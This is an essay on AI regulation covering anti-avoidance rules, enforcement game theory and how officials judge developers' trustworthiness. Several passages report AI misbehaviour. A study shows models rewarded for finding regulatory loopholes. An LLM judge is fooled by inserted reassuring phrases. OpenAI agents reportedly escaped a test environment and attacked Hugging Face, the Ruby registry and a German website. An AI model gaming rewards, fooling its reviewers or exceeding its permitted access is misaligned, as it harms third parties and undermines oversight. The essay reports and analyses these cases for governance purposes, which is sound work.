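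Still, the Basel banking rules are a warning for AI regulators. Adding detail made the rules more expensive to follow and gave banks new things to manipulate. Haldane and Madouros wanted simpler rules and more room for supervisors' judgment, which bank examiners already use widely.

### Anti-avoidance rules in tax

Tax authorities face creative compliance constantly, and many have a general anti-avoidance rule, a standard that lets officials cancel the benefit of a scheme that satisfies the detailed rules only on paper. In *Making tax law more certain*, Braithwaite proposed going further by making the general principle binding, so that it would override any specific rule it conflicted with.

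Britain's version, in force since 2013, is more cautious. Officials first ask whether a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement. If so, they ask whether it could reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action, given Parliament's aims and whether the steps were contrived. An independent panel gives its opinion before the tax authority acts, and the taxpayer can go to court. The double use of "reasonable" protects taxpayers because the rule does not apply to a scheme that reasonable people could disagree about.

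An AI law could use a similar rule against a developer that splits one large upgrade into five to avoid retesting. The rule might let officials treat the five as one if avoiding the test was a main purpose of the split and no ordinary engineering reason explained it. A developer that released five updates because its engineers finished them at different times could show its plans and schedules. Legislators would not have to lower the limit for everybody, so companies that make small upgrades for ordinary reasons would avoid most of the burden.

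Such a rule requires officials to judge the purpose of one arrangement. They don't have to decide whether the company is trustworthy in general, and a company with an excellent reputation can still lose. The rule is therefore an alternative to both endlessly patching loopholes and judging whether to trust the company.

An anti-avoidance rule does nothing about the efficient small model in the compute example, because its developer was not avoiding anything. Officials also have to find out about a scheme before they can cancel it, so Britain has required promoters of certain tax schemes to disclose them since 2004. An AI law could similarly require a developer to tell the regulator when it relies on an exemption, or when a model comes within, say, 20 percent of a threshold.

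A more modest measure is a purpose clause, which states what a law is for and can require courts to interpret every provision accordingly. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends purpose clauses for compute thresholds, along with frequent reviews, though it acknowledges little empirical evidence on whether they work.

### Why some checklists cannot separate developers

Better wording cannot solve every problem. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) studied a regulator that has defined compliance exactly but can see only how a model behaves in tests. In their mathematical model, a developer pays a fee to enter the market and chooses a licence under which its earnings depend on the test results. The regulator wants every compliant developer to expect to earn more than the fee, and every non-compliant one to expect to earn no more than the fee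 and so stay out.

They proved that such a scheme exists if and only if the set of failing patterns of results is closed and convex. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two failing patterns also fails.

Many checklists break the second condition. Suppose a model must average above 50 on each of two safety tests. Model A averages 90 and 20, and model B averages 20 and 90, so both fail. A developer that sends each question to A or B at random will average 55 on both tests and pass without improving either model.

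The regulator cannot fix this by adjusting the licences. The mixture's expected earnings are the average of what A and B would earn, so if the mixture can recover a licence's fee, at least one of A and B can too. If the regulator keeps all three out, it also excludes an honest developer whose single model happens to produce the same pattern of results as the mixture, even though that developer meets the stated requirement.

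Some simpler rules, such as a single threshold on an average score, satisfy the theorem's condition, so the scheme can work with them. In one experiment, two developers had image classifiers that told land birds from water birds. One classifier often relied on the background of the picture, and its developer never earned back the fee of 15. The other developer's licence rose to the maximum of 250.

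No current AI law sells licences this way. The proof assumes that developers know how their models will perform and act on expected profit, and that the regulator cannot look inside. An inspector who could see a developer switching between two bad models would not need to infer it from scores. The result is therefore partly an argument for inside access, which may let officials be less strict with other developers.

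### How AI changes the costs

AI is making loopholes easier to find. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings, 32 of which reproduced real regulations as they stood before officials closed known loopholes. A model read the rules and the scoring system, proposed plans, and received rewards for plans that scored well. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, the researchers' system patched the rules and the model tried again.

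The model rediscovered 61 percent of the real loopholes. In the airline setting, a single plan for cheap tickets used tricks matching nine of the ten changes that had tightened the real rules. The model was a fairly small open one, and stronger models would probably do better. Training was only part of the reason, because the same model found 54 percent without the extra training when it had the same number of attempts. The data it was first trained on may also have described some of these loopholes. But it found about half of those that researchers had planted in invented rules, so memory can't explain everything.

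In five settings that ran for 100 rounds, new loopholes kept accumulating even after patching, and later plans often preserved an old trick while complying with the wording of the patch. This supports the claim that a determined company will always find a loophole. But the experiment may exaggerate how hard it is to draft good rules, because a language model wrote the patches, and many of them addressed the visible symptom without fixing the underlying mechanism. The results also come from simulations in which another model judged success. Liu and colleagues present them as evidence of a mechanism and do not estimate real damage.

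Earlier work on tax shows how quickly AI has improved at finding loopholes. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025), a tax expert graded 72 strategies from two models released in 2024. Only 18 fully worked, although one appeared to be new. Many of the lawyers who normally do such work charge over $1,000 an hour. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a prototype that searched a formal version of the law. It was limited mainly because language models were not good enough at translating legal text into formal rules.

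Governments can use the same tools. Liu and colleagues suggest that a regulator let a model search a draft rule for loopholes for months before the rule takes effect. But the final text is public, and a developer can then search it with a newer model that the regulator may not have. The developer can also change its plans much faster than a US federal agency can change a rule, because the agency must usually invite public comment and wait 30 days after publishing the new version.

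When searching for loopholes takes little effort, standards become more attractive as a backstop because they have no exact wording for a company to exploit. But applying a standard takes skilled people, and regulators may want models to do some of the work. Sarkar (2026), in *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation*, tested this on invented advertisements for cryptoassets. Under the British standard that an advertisement be "fair, clear and not misleading", a model reached the correct verdict 96 percent of the time. Under a broader duty to deliver good outcomes for customers, the figure was 74 percent.

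Sarkar then added reassuring phrases, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", to advertisements that broke the broader duty. Accuracy fell to 27 percent, while under the fairness standard it stayed at 92 percent on similarly altered advertisements. The test had only 28 altered advertisements, Sarkar alone decided the correct answers, and stronger models might resist the trick. Even so, a developer that knew which model would review its safety framework could try thousands of versions until one passed. A regulator that uses a model to review frameworks would need a person to check what the developer actually does.

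AI should also make strict rules cheaper to obey. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect models to run evaluations, compile transparency reports and watch for incidents. They propose "automatability triggers", under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. They cite an estimate that an average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, and automation could save some of that. Small developers would benefit most, because they have fewer people to share the work. In the compute example, a cheap automated test could remove much of the $60 million that harmless developers would have to spend.

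O'Keefe and Frazier separate the cost of paperwork from the cost of changing a product, and accept that regulation can remain expensive after automation. Better software will not help a developer when a crude threshold subjects its safe model to the rule. If the rule makes every such model wait three months, the careful developer loses three months of sales even if it completes the forms quickly.

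## The case for treating developers differently

A regulator could spare careful developers some of that delay by treating them differently from careless ones. One reason to do so is that companies vary in how willing they are to comply. Chester Bowles, who ran US price controls during the Second World War, thought that 20 percent of firms would obey any rule, 5 percent would try to evade it, and the other 75 percent would obey as long as they believed the government would punish the 5 percent. These were one official's impressions, and the proportions among AI developers may be quite different.

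A regulator that is tough on all of these firms treats the willing ones as suspects, and they may respond by doing only the minimum. If it is lenient with all of them, the 75 percent will see the evaders profit. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended that regulators begin by cooperating with every company and get tougher with those that take advantage.

### Inspection by the book

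Much of the American evidence against uniform toughness comes from interviews. For *Going by the Book*, Bardach and Kagan interviewed officials and regulated businesses and concluded that flexible enforcement works better than legalistic enforcement. They argued that an inspector who enforces every rule in a factory may miss a more serious danger that no rule covers, and will make the managers less willing to help.

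*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes two pollution cases in California that fit this argument. In one district, the agency let a firm change its production process instead of installing a scrubber, the filtering device the rules required. The firm cut its emissions by more than a scrubber would have, and at lower cost. In another district, a firm and the agency fought a long legal battle over a similar rule. The firm eventually installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it at minimal efficiency. Two cases can't show that the agencies' attitudes caused the difference, since the first firm may have been more willing to cooperate from the start.

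A friendly inspector may also learn more. Braithwaite and his colleagues watched nursing home inspections in the United States and Australia, where teams rarely left without a useful tip from staff. Inspectors who behaved like police officers heard much less. AI regulators would also badly need tips from staff.

But companies can exploit a friendly inspector. Many of the workplace-safety inspectors whom Bardach and Kagan interviewed remembered at least one firm that had earned relaxed visits by cooperating and then used them to hide violations.

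### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite drew their recommendation as a pyramid. At the wide base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the company. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then prosecutes. Near the top it suspends the company's licence, and at the very top it takes the licence away for good. When the company reforms, the regulator returns to milder measures and does not hold a grudge.

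The intermediate steps are there because a regulator whose only penalty is enormous often can't use it. If a broadcasting regulator can only take a television station off the air, the station knows it will get away with anything short of an outrage. Penalties can also be too small. Ayres and Braithwaite thought that the US workplace-safety agency annoyed firms with "flea-bite fines" and had no severe penalty in reserve, so it lost their cooperation without deterring them.

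California's AI law has a similar weakness because its largest fine is tiny for a frontier developer. The European Commission can take more steps, from technical dialogue up to recalling a model.

The pyramid mostly doesn't depend on officials knowing which companies are sincere. In the nursing homes, some managers cared mainly about money and some mainly about the residents. Others insisted on a minimum standard of care and then made as much profit as they could, and the same manager could behave differently from one month to the next. Ayres and Braithwaite advised inspectors not to sort managers in advance. Persuasion would work on a manager with a conscience, fines would work on one who wanted profit, and closing the home would stop one who responded to neither. The regulator learns which kind of manager it is dealing with from how the manager responds to each step.

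People are also more likely to regard coercion as legitimate if the regulator has tried dialogue first, as Parker (2021) explains in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*.

### The enforcement game

Scholz reached much the same recommendation while assuming that companies care only about money. He treated enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating once but both do better if neither cheats. In each round, a developer complies or evades, and the regulator is flexible or strict. The table gives the developer's payoffs, using common textbook numbers.

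| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator is strict |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | 3 | 0 |
| Developer evades | 5 | 1 |

In a single round, the developer does better by evading, whatever the regulator does. In a repeated game, the regulator can make its next move depend on what the developer did. Suppose the regulator is flexible until the developer evades, and strict from then on. Let *w* be the weight the developer puts on the next round, so that a payoff of 1 is worth *w* now if it comes next round and *w*² if it comes the round after.

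A developer that always complies gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*). If it evades, it gets 5 once. From then on it faces a strict regulator, so its best choice is to keep evading for 1 per round, and the total is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Complying is at least as good if

3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Cooperation lasts only if the developer values the next round at least half as much as the present one.

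The drawback of permanent punishment is that a blacklisted developer has no reason to reform. Scholz preferred tit for tat, in which the regulator is strict only in the round after an evasion. This is more forgiving but easier to exploit. A developer could alternate between evading and complying, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. With the payoffs in the table, steady compliance beats this only if *w* is at least 2/3. A developer with a weight of 0.6 would comply under the threat of permanent punishment but evade every other round under tit for tat.

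In Scholz's own example, where costs ranged from $1 million to $4 million, a weight of one half was enough even for tit for tat. He estimated that an ordinary industrial company had a year-to-year weight of about 0.8, so most companies should cooperate. But this assumes the regulator discovers an evasion within a year. If discovery takes two years, the weight falls to 0.8², or 0.64. If it takes four, the weight falls to 0.41, so a developer that can hide a badly run test for that long has little to fear from either strategy.

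Neither strategy involves an opinion about anybody's character. The regulator only has to know what the developer did.

### Where AI strains the model

Under tit for tat, a persistent evader can exploit the regulator only once, which Scholz counted as an advantage. With AI, even once may be too often, because no later penalty can recover a dangerous model stolen through a developer's carelessness.

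Suppose that the regulator also gets 3 per round from mutual cooperation and 1 from a standoff, and that its own weight is 0.8. Lasting cooperation is then worth 15 to it and a lasting standoff 5, so it gains 10 from a friendly start with a willing developer. Suppose also that a friendly start with an unwilling developer leads to a disaster that lowers its payoff by 1,000, and that strictness would have prevented this. The regulator should then start in a friendly way only if it is about 99 percent sure that the developer is willing. These numbers are invented, but even a very small chance of bad faith can outweigh the benefits of cooperation when the damage is large and permanent.

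A regulator could respond by starting higher on the pyramid for some duties. It might forgive a late transparency report but still block the release of any model that hasn't been tested for biological-weapons skills. Ayres and Braithwaite expected the steps to differ between industries. Drug regulators, for example, already require approval before a new product can be sold.

The race between developers can also make cooperation harder to sustain. Scholz's weight on future rounds includes the chance that there will be another round. A developer might expect that by next year it will have lost the race or Congress will have replaced the rules. If it sees only a 60 percent chance of facing the same regulator under the same rules, its weight drops from 0.8 to 0.48, just below the 0.5 needed for cooperation even under permanent punishment. Being first may also increase the payoff from evasion.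 If that payoff is 11 instead of 5, the developer needs a weight of (11 − 3)/(11 − 1), or 0.8, to cooperate.

On the other hand, developers release models often. A regulator that checks every release can interact with each developer several times a year, so a developer that cheats will soon face the consequences.

It is less clear whether the small number of developers helps or hurts oversight. It makes inspection much easier. Scholz cites one federal workplace-safety inspector for every 1,515 sites, while the European Commission has 36 evaluators, or several for each frontier developer. But it also makes the threat of closure, at the top of the pyramid, less believable. A state can close one nursing home out of hundreds, whereas closing one of the handful of frontier developers would disrupt millions of customers and perhaps the government itself. A few companies can also resist together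 more easily than hundreds can. Scholz thought that joint resistance usually fails because each firm is tempted to settle separately with the regulator, but that temptation may be weaker among five firms that watch each other closely.

### Tests of responsive regulation

The evidence that responsive regulation works is mixed. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (4)* (2020) summarises a systematic review that began with more than 1,000 articles and found only 30 that had directly measured performance. Across the 24 cases these covered, responsive regulation did better than the alternatives in eight and worse in six. In the other ten, it made no difference, or the result depended on how officials carried it out or on other reforms made at the same time.

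The successes included higher sales-tax revenue in Florida and larger energy savings by Chinese firms. But half of the favourable results were reported without numbers, and many researchers had looked only a few years after the policy began. A split of eight to six is close to what we would expect if the approach made little difference on average, though this count leaves out the size of each effect.

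Regulators may also rarely do what the theory recommends. Nielsen and Parker (2009), in *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, asked businesses how an enforcement agency had reacted to them during investigations. They found little tit for tat. Where it did occur, they found a little evidence that it changed firms' behaviour and none that it changed their attitudes. A more conciliatory style, based on repairing harm, improved attitudes but did not change behaviour. Parker and Nielsen (2011) later reported findings that supported the theory, but only a minority of businesses saw Australia's competition regulator as responsive.

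The *Responsive regulation* page on John Braithwaite's website lists several more recent studies as evidence that the approach works. Braithwaite helped invent the approach, so the list is a better guide to the favourable evidence than to the evidence as a whole.

Some of the failures Regulatory Frontlines describes would be easy to repeat with AI. Companies sometimes had all the legally required procedures on paper but didn't apply them, and only monitoring could reveal this. Untrained inspectors applied the steps inconsistently. Companies that didn't understand the approach mistook escalation for bullying. When an accident followed a period of lenient enforcement, the public blamed the leniency, and the regulator could destroy the trust it had built by suddenly becoming severe. A serious AI incident would probably put an oversight office under the same pressure.

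### Regulating the company instead of the model

Responsive regulation follows a company's behaviour over time, so it fits badly with laws that apply to one model at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should apply to large developers as organisations. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous year or plans to do so in the current one. They estimate that between five and ten American companies are at the frontier.

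One of their reasons is that computing thresholds have missed capable models. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at mathematics and programming but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations. Another reason is that some dangers don't come from any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet new employees, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent such mistakes. Two models that are each fairly safe could also be dangerous together, if one is a skilled autonomous agent and the other has the knowledge needed to make a biological threat.

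The approach would also close the loophole of splitting one large upgrade into five. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities they have found in their models and how they tested for them, so the number of upgrades would make no difference. They would also require a report between these intervals when a developer makes a major decision that is likely to increase capabilities or risks substantially. Officials would still have to decide what counts as major.

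Most of the ways of regulating a company that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss don't require judging its character. They describe duties ranging from light to very strict but don't endorse particular ones.

| Possible requirement | What an official has to establish | Judgment of motives or character |
|---|---|---|
| Spending above $1 billion | What the accounts show | None |
| Treating linked companies as one | Who controls them and how they operate | Little, though signs of deliberate evasion may matter |
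| Regular reports on capabilities and tests | Whether the reports are complete and accurate | None |
| A risk plan, a chief risk officer or outside auditors | Whether they exist and do their job | None, but some judgment of competence |
| Oversight like that of nuclear plants, with staff clearances | Whether particular people are reliable | Substantial, but about individuals |

An inspector can read the access records to check whether a developer limits access to its most valuable algorithms. The answer is the same whether the company does so out of concern for the public or fear of its competitors. Entity-based regulation therefore gives officials a wider view of what a company does, without their having to judge its sincerity. It also treats every company above the threshold alike, unless legislators add something like the pyramid.

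### Zero trust

Others think regulators should not rely on a company's goodwill at all. In 2023 three American advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, the AI Now Institute and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, applied the term "zero trust" to AI. The term comes from computer security, where it describes a network that checks every request, even from a user who has already logged in. The groups wanted simple, firm rules and a requirement that companies prove their systems were not harmful.

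Supporters of this view can accept that every developer is sincere today, because commercial pressure or new leaders could change that. A rule that works only while the company means well will fail when the public most needs it. A sincere developer loses little by proving that it is doing what it would have done anyway. It may even gain, because it can delay a release for safety without losing customers to a less careful competitor.

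Some critics within the AI safety community make the related complaint that their colleagues are too lenient with the leading developers. Many safety researchers know people who work at these companies and regard them, often correctly, as competent and well-meaning. The critics think this leads the community to accept thoughtful essays and admissions that "we can do better" as evidence of good conduct, although a company sacrifices almost nothing by offering them. Decent employees also don't determine what a company does under commercial pressure. These critics would relax only after a company made real sacrifices, such as publishing an account of an incident before any outsider discovers it. This approach still treats companies according to their behaviour, and differs from Ayres and Braithwaite's mainly in starting from distrust.

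The zero-trust argument is most convincing when applied to inspections. Ayres and Braithwaite warn that honest people resent being treated as cheats, but airline passengers seldom take a metal detector as an accusation, because everybody walks through it. A regulator could inspect all frontier developers thoroughly and still respond gently to the honest mistakes it finds. Tit for tat depends on such inspections, since a regulator can't respond to an evasion it hasn't noticed.

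Universal inspection does have a drawback in Scholz's model, because being left alone is part of the reward for cooperating. In his invented workplace-safety example, a firm needed a weight of 0.67 to cooperate. When monitoring became more effective against mostly compliant firms but not against evasive ones, the figure rose to 0.92. But the regulator can offer other rewards. When it let cooperative firms use methods that cut their costs by 10 percent, the figure fell from 0.67 to 0.23. An AI regulator could similarly inspect every developer and let those with good records replace a required test with a better one of their own, if they show that the replacement works.

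The argument is weaker on firm rules and the burden of proof. Nobody can yet prove that a frontier model is harmless, because the tests aren't good enough. If officials strictly required such proof, they would have to block every model. If they accepted less, they would again be using discretion to decide how much evidence was enough.

### Like treatment for like conduct

The pyramid also faces the principled objection that the same conduct deserves the same treatment. Suppose two developers each report a serious incident five days late. An official fines one and phones the other because she thinks the second company is honest. Both delays exposed the public to the same danger. The fined company did nothing worse than its competitor, but it loses ground because lenient treatment is worth money. Companies may object even to unequal inspection. When the US workplace-safety agency chose certain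 industries for closer attention, this looked discriminatory and caused the agency political and legal trouble.

Much of the objection no longer applies if the official is responding to conduct. The fined developer may have been late twice before, or may have hidden the incident until a journalist called. In either case, its conduct beyond the five days differs from its competitor's. A regulator could publish its steps in advance and, as in tit for tat, apply a single rule to everyone, so that any company with the same record receives the same response.

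The objection still holds when the official relies on an impression. Scholz notes that inspectors who can't see serious violations directly look for substitutes, including managers' attitudes and the general state of the premises. Officials could then treat two companies with identical records differently because one has a more reassuring chief executive. This would be fair only if the impression predicted something about the company's conduct, and it is uncertain whether officials can identify willing companies this way. Relying on impressions also lets officials reward their friends.

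Even a company's record depends partly on how often officials inspect it. If they distrust a developer, they will inspect it more often and find more breaches, which will then seem to justify their distrust. To compare developers fairly, a regulator would have to inspect all of them equally often, or at least count the breaches it finds per inspection.

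## Can a regulator tell which developers are trustworthy?

Suppose officials assess 100 developers, 20 of which act in bad faith, and each assessment has an 80 percent chance of being right. (There are only a handful of frontier developers, but 100 makes the arithmetic easier.) On average, officials would trust 64 of the 80 developers acting in good faith and 4 of the 20 acting in bad faith, so about 6 percent of those they trusted would be acting in bad faith. They would distrust the other 32, half of which would be acting in good faith.

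Insincere companies can also learn what officials look for and imitate it. If officials then catch only 40 percent of them, about 16 percent of the trusted companies are insincere. If officials skipped the assessment and trusted every company, that share would be 20 percent, so the assessment helps very little.

| | Assessments right 80% of the time | Insincere developers imitate the signals |
|---|---|---|
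| Sincere and trusted | 64 | 64 |
| Insincere and trusted | 4 | 12 |
| Sincere and distrusted | 16 | 16 |
| Insincere and distrusted | 16 | 8 |
| Insincere share of the trusted | 6% | 16% |
| Sincere share of the distrusted | 50% | 67% |

Errors this large matter most when officials decide who may operate. In the earlier example of a possible disaster, a regulator needed to be about 99 percent sure of a developer's sincerity before treating it gently, and one favourable assessment gives only 94 percent. Each independent favourable assessment multiplies the odds of sincerity by four, so officials would need three in all. If insincere companies imitate the signals, each favourable assessment multiplies the odds by only four-thirds, and officials would need twelve. They would be unlikely to get twelve independent assessments, because the assessors would be relying on the same managers and documents.

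The same evidence is quite useful for deciding which companies to inspect. An official who picks companies at random finds an insincere one on one visit in five. Visiting the distrusted companies raises that to one in two, or one in three once insincere companies imitate sincere ones. But after that imitation, 12 of the 20 insincere companies are on the trusted list, so officials should still visit trusted companies regularly.

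A general rating of a company's trustworthiness is a poor guide to whether it honestly believed its own reading of an ambiguous rule. An official who relied on the rating would disbelieve one sincere developer in five. The rating is also a poor basis for penalties. If officials doubled the fine for every company they distrusted, at least half of the companies paying extra would be sincere. Documents about the particular act are better evidence for both purposes.

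The 80 percent figure is invented, and officials would struggle to measure their real accuracy. If one of five developers is insincere, an official who calls all five trustworthy is right 80 percent of the time but misses the insincere one. An official who tosses a coin for each company has a 19 percent chance of getting at least four of the five right. To learn what share of insincere developers they catch, officials need many cases in which bad faith later came to light. A nursing-home regulator might have hundreds of such cases, but an AI regulator might have one or none.

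### Signals that are expensive to fake

Officials could improve their chances of identifying sincere companies by relying on signals that insincere ones wouldn't find worth copying. A signal separates the two if the benefit of being trusted outweighs the burden of sending it for a sincere company, but not for an insincere one.

Suppose being trusted is worth $50 million to a developer, because officials inspect it less and approve its releases sooner. A published statement of values costs almost nothing, so every company will publish one. Delaying a model by six weeks might cost $40 million in sales, but it would cost sincere and insincere companies about the same, and both would accept the delay. Giving outside evaluators access might cost $5 million in staff time. If a company with something to hide also has a 50 percent chance of being caught and losing $200 million, its expected cost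 is $105 million, and it will keep the evaluators out.

The insincere company can get around this by limiting what the evaluators see. If that brings the chance of exposure below 22.5 percent, hosting them costs the company less than $50 million on average, and it can afford to appear open.

### Promises kept and dropped

Officials learn little about a developer from a promise until keeping it becomes inconvenient. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. All but xAI did. xAI published a draft covering future models and promised a revised version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

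The companies' reports on new models have been less punctual. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model card, which describes the model and its tests, about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without such a report, saying the model was not at the frontier. Meta's card for Llama 4 mentioned tests for chemical and biological dangers but gave no scores. xAI published a card for Grok 4 six weeks after the model's release. Anthropic published reports alongside its main models that year.

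Anthropic's record on its framework is more mixed. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the security standard for that class of model so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. This resembles the earlier example of a developer that moves its limit just before a launch. In February 2026 Anthropic also dropped its promise that, regardless of what its competitors did, it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI had reserved the right in April 2025 to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones. Google's February 2025 revision described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, which would do little good if only one company adopted them.

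A developer could make these changes in good faith. A company that adopts a safeguard alone may lose customers without making the world much safer, and a developer that has learned more about security may have good reason to revise a standard. But a company that never intended to keep commitments that hurt its business would make the same changes. Officials should also be careful about counting broken promises, because a company that promised nothing specific would have a cleaner record than Anthropic, which made a demanding promise and then abandoned it.

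### Candour about incidents

Developers disclosed some incidents before any American law required them to. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to break into other organisations. The same month, Google described malware that called on its Gemini model. When xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations in May 2025, the company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and began publishing them.

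Some of those disclosures were more likely than others to hurt the developers' reputations. Anthropic and Google reported that criminals had misused their products, and could present themselves as having caught the criminals. xAI explained something its users had already seen. Meta's internal guidelines allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta confirmed this and removed the passage in August 2025 only after Reuters asked about it.

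OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is harder to assess. In July it revealed that its agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, counts more than 17,000 actions in the attack, which lasted a weekend. Hugging Face knew about the attack and reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI probably could not have kept it quiet for long. But OpenAI also brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in August. A company that only wanted to limit the damage might not have invited an outside investigation.

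Less visible incidents provide a better test. OpenAI did not tell the European Commission about its agents' attack on the Ruby registry in May. In a September letter, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) raised another case, in which agents had hijacked a German website. Researchers who investigated the hijacking suggested that OpenAI knew about it by June and took steps to cut off access. The office asked when OpenAI learned that its agents might have used other sites to coordinate, and why it had not disclosed those incidents. If OpenAI knew in June and kept quiet until outsiders found the site, that would be stronger evidence about its candour than anything it published on Hugging Face.

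A regulator needs to know whether the company or an outsider discovered each incident first. The number of incidents a company reports is a poor measure of its trustworthiness, because a company that looks hard for incidents and reports them all will appear more dangerous than one that does neither.

### Treatment of internal critics

How a company treats employees who raise concerns affects how much others learn about its problems. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (October 1, 2026) reported OpenAI's first statement on the three departures. The company said its investigation had confirmed that the researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

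The three safety researchers were Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) describes an open letter in which they gave their side to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him he was being fired for how he communicated with it. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni thinks OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. All three also feared that how OpenAI had talked about the firings would discourage other employees from speaking up.

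OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "significant breach of trust", but OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had shared or which rule they had broken.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company has to protect its secrets, and an employee whose job is to brief outside evaluators might still send them something he shouldn't. The company might also enforce its rules more strictly against people who embarrass it. An official with legal power to demand documents could compare the messages with the written policy and check whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for similar conduct. Without those documents, outsiders can confirm only that the dismissals happened and that the two sides disagree about why.

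Other developers have had similar disputes. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern in which executives support an idealistic team, lose interest, and disband it in a reorganisation once its members complain in public. Its examples include Frances Haugen, who leaked documents from Meta, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who says Google fired her, though Google said she resigned. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised it, and Anthropic released some former employees from promises not to disparage the company.

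A lack of public criticism from a developer's employees is only weak evidence that the developer is trustworthy. The company may treat its staff well, or it may have frightened them or hired people who don't worry about safety.

### Restraint and governance

Anthropic has recently given up more time than its competitors by postponing training of its next model until at least January 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Officials would need the company's internal forecasts to estimate how much it gave up.

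Amodei also explains how restraint can benefit a company. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its responsible practices persuaded them to join, and he says that rivals then take more interest in those practices. If caution attracts talented staff and sometimes customers, Anthropic gives up less by being cautious than it seems to, so its caution is weaker evidence of sincerity. But a company that benefits from being careful has a reason to remain so even under a more cynical chief executive.

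In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) to run more safety tests, then released it in August. Restraint is weaker evidence of good faith when a developer is under pressure. For example, xAI stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing in January 2026, after regulators in several countries had begun to investigate.

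Outsiders can easily look up a developer's governance structure, but they can't easily predict whether it will work. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, meaning its directors may weigh a public mission against profit. A separate trust can choose most of its board. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. xAI was a public benefit corporation until it dropped that status in 2024. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders hold most of the votes at its parent company.

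A company gives up little by creating a safety committee if it expects the committee never to overrule its leaders. The best evidence that a committee has real power is a decision that the leaders disliked but obeyed. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and most of the directors agreed to step down. Whether or not the board was right, its legal power to remove him turned out to be much weaker in practice than it had seemed.

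### Observation in place of trust

All of these signals leave officials guessing about what goes on inside the company. An embedded evaluator, an independent assessor who works inside a developer with access close to an employee's, can observe it directly. Bank regulators have long placed resident examiners in large banks for a similar purpose. An evaluator who could read the engineers' plans and the test logs would probably notice if a developer was splitting up its upgrades or running its tests badly, without having to judge whether the managers were sincere.

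OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but evaluators have usually worked through an external connection and depended on the developer for everything else. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received a version without the usual safeguards and could read the model's unedited reasoning. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

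METR saw different evidence at Anthropic for its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It read a draft of the company's internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of a risk report. It also received answers to more than two dozen questions. That is a good deal of evidence, but an evaluator who works from a company's answers still needs them to be honest and complete.

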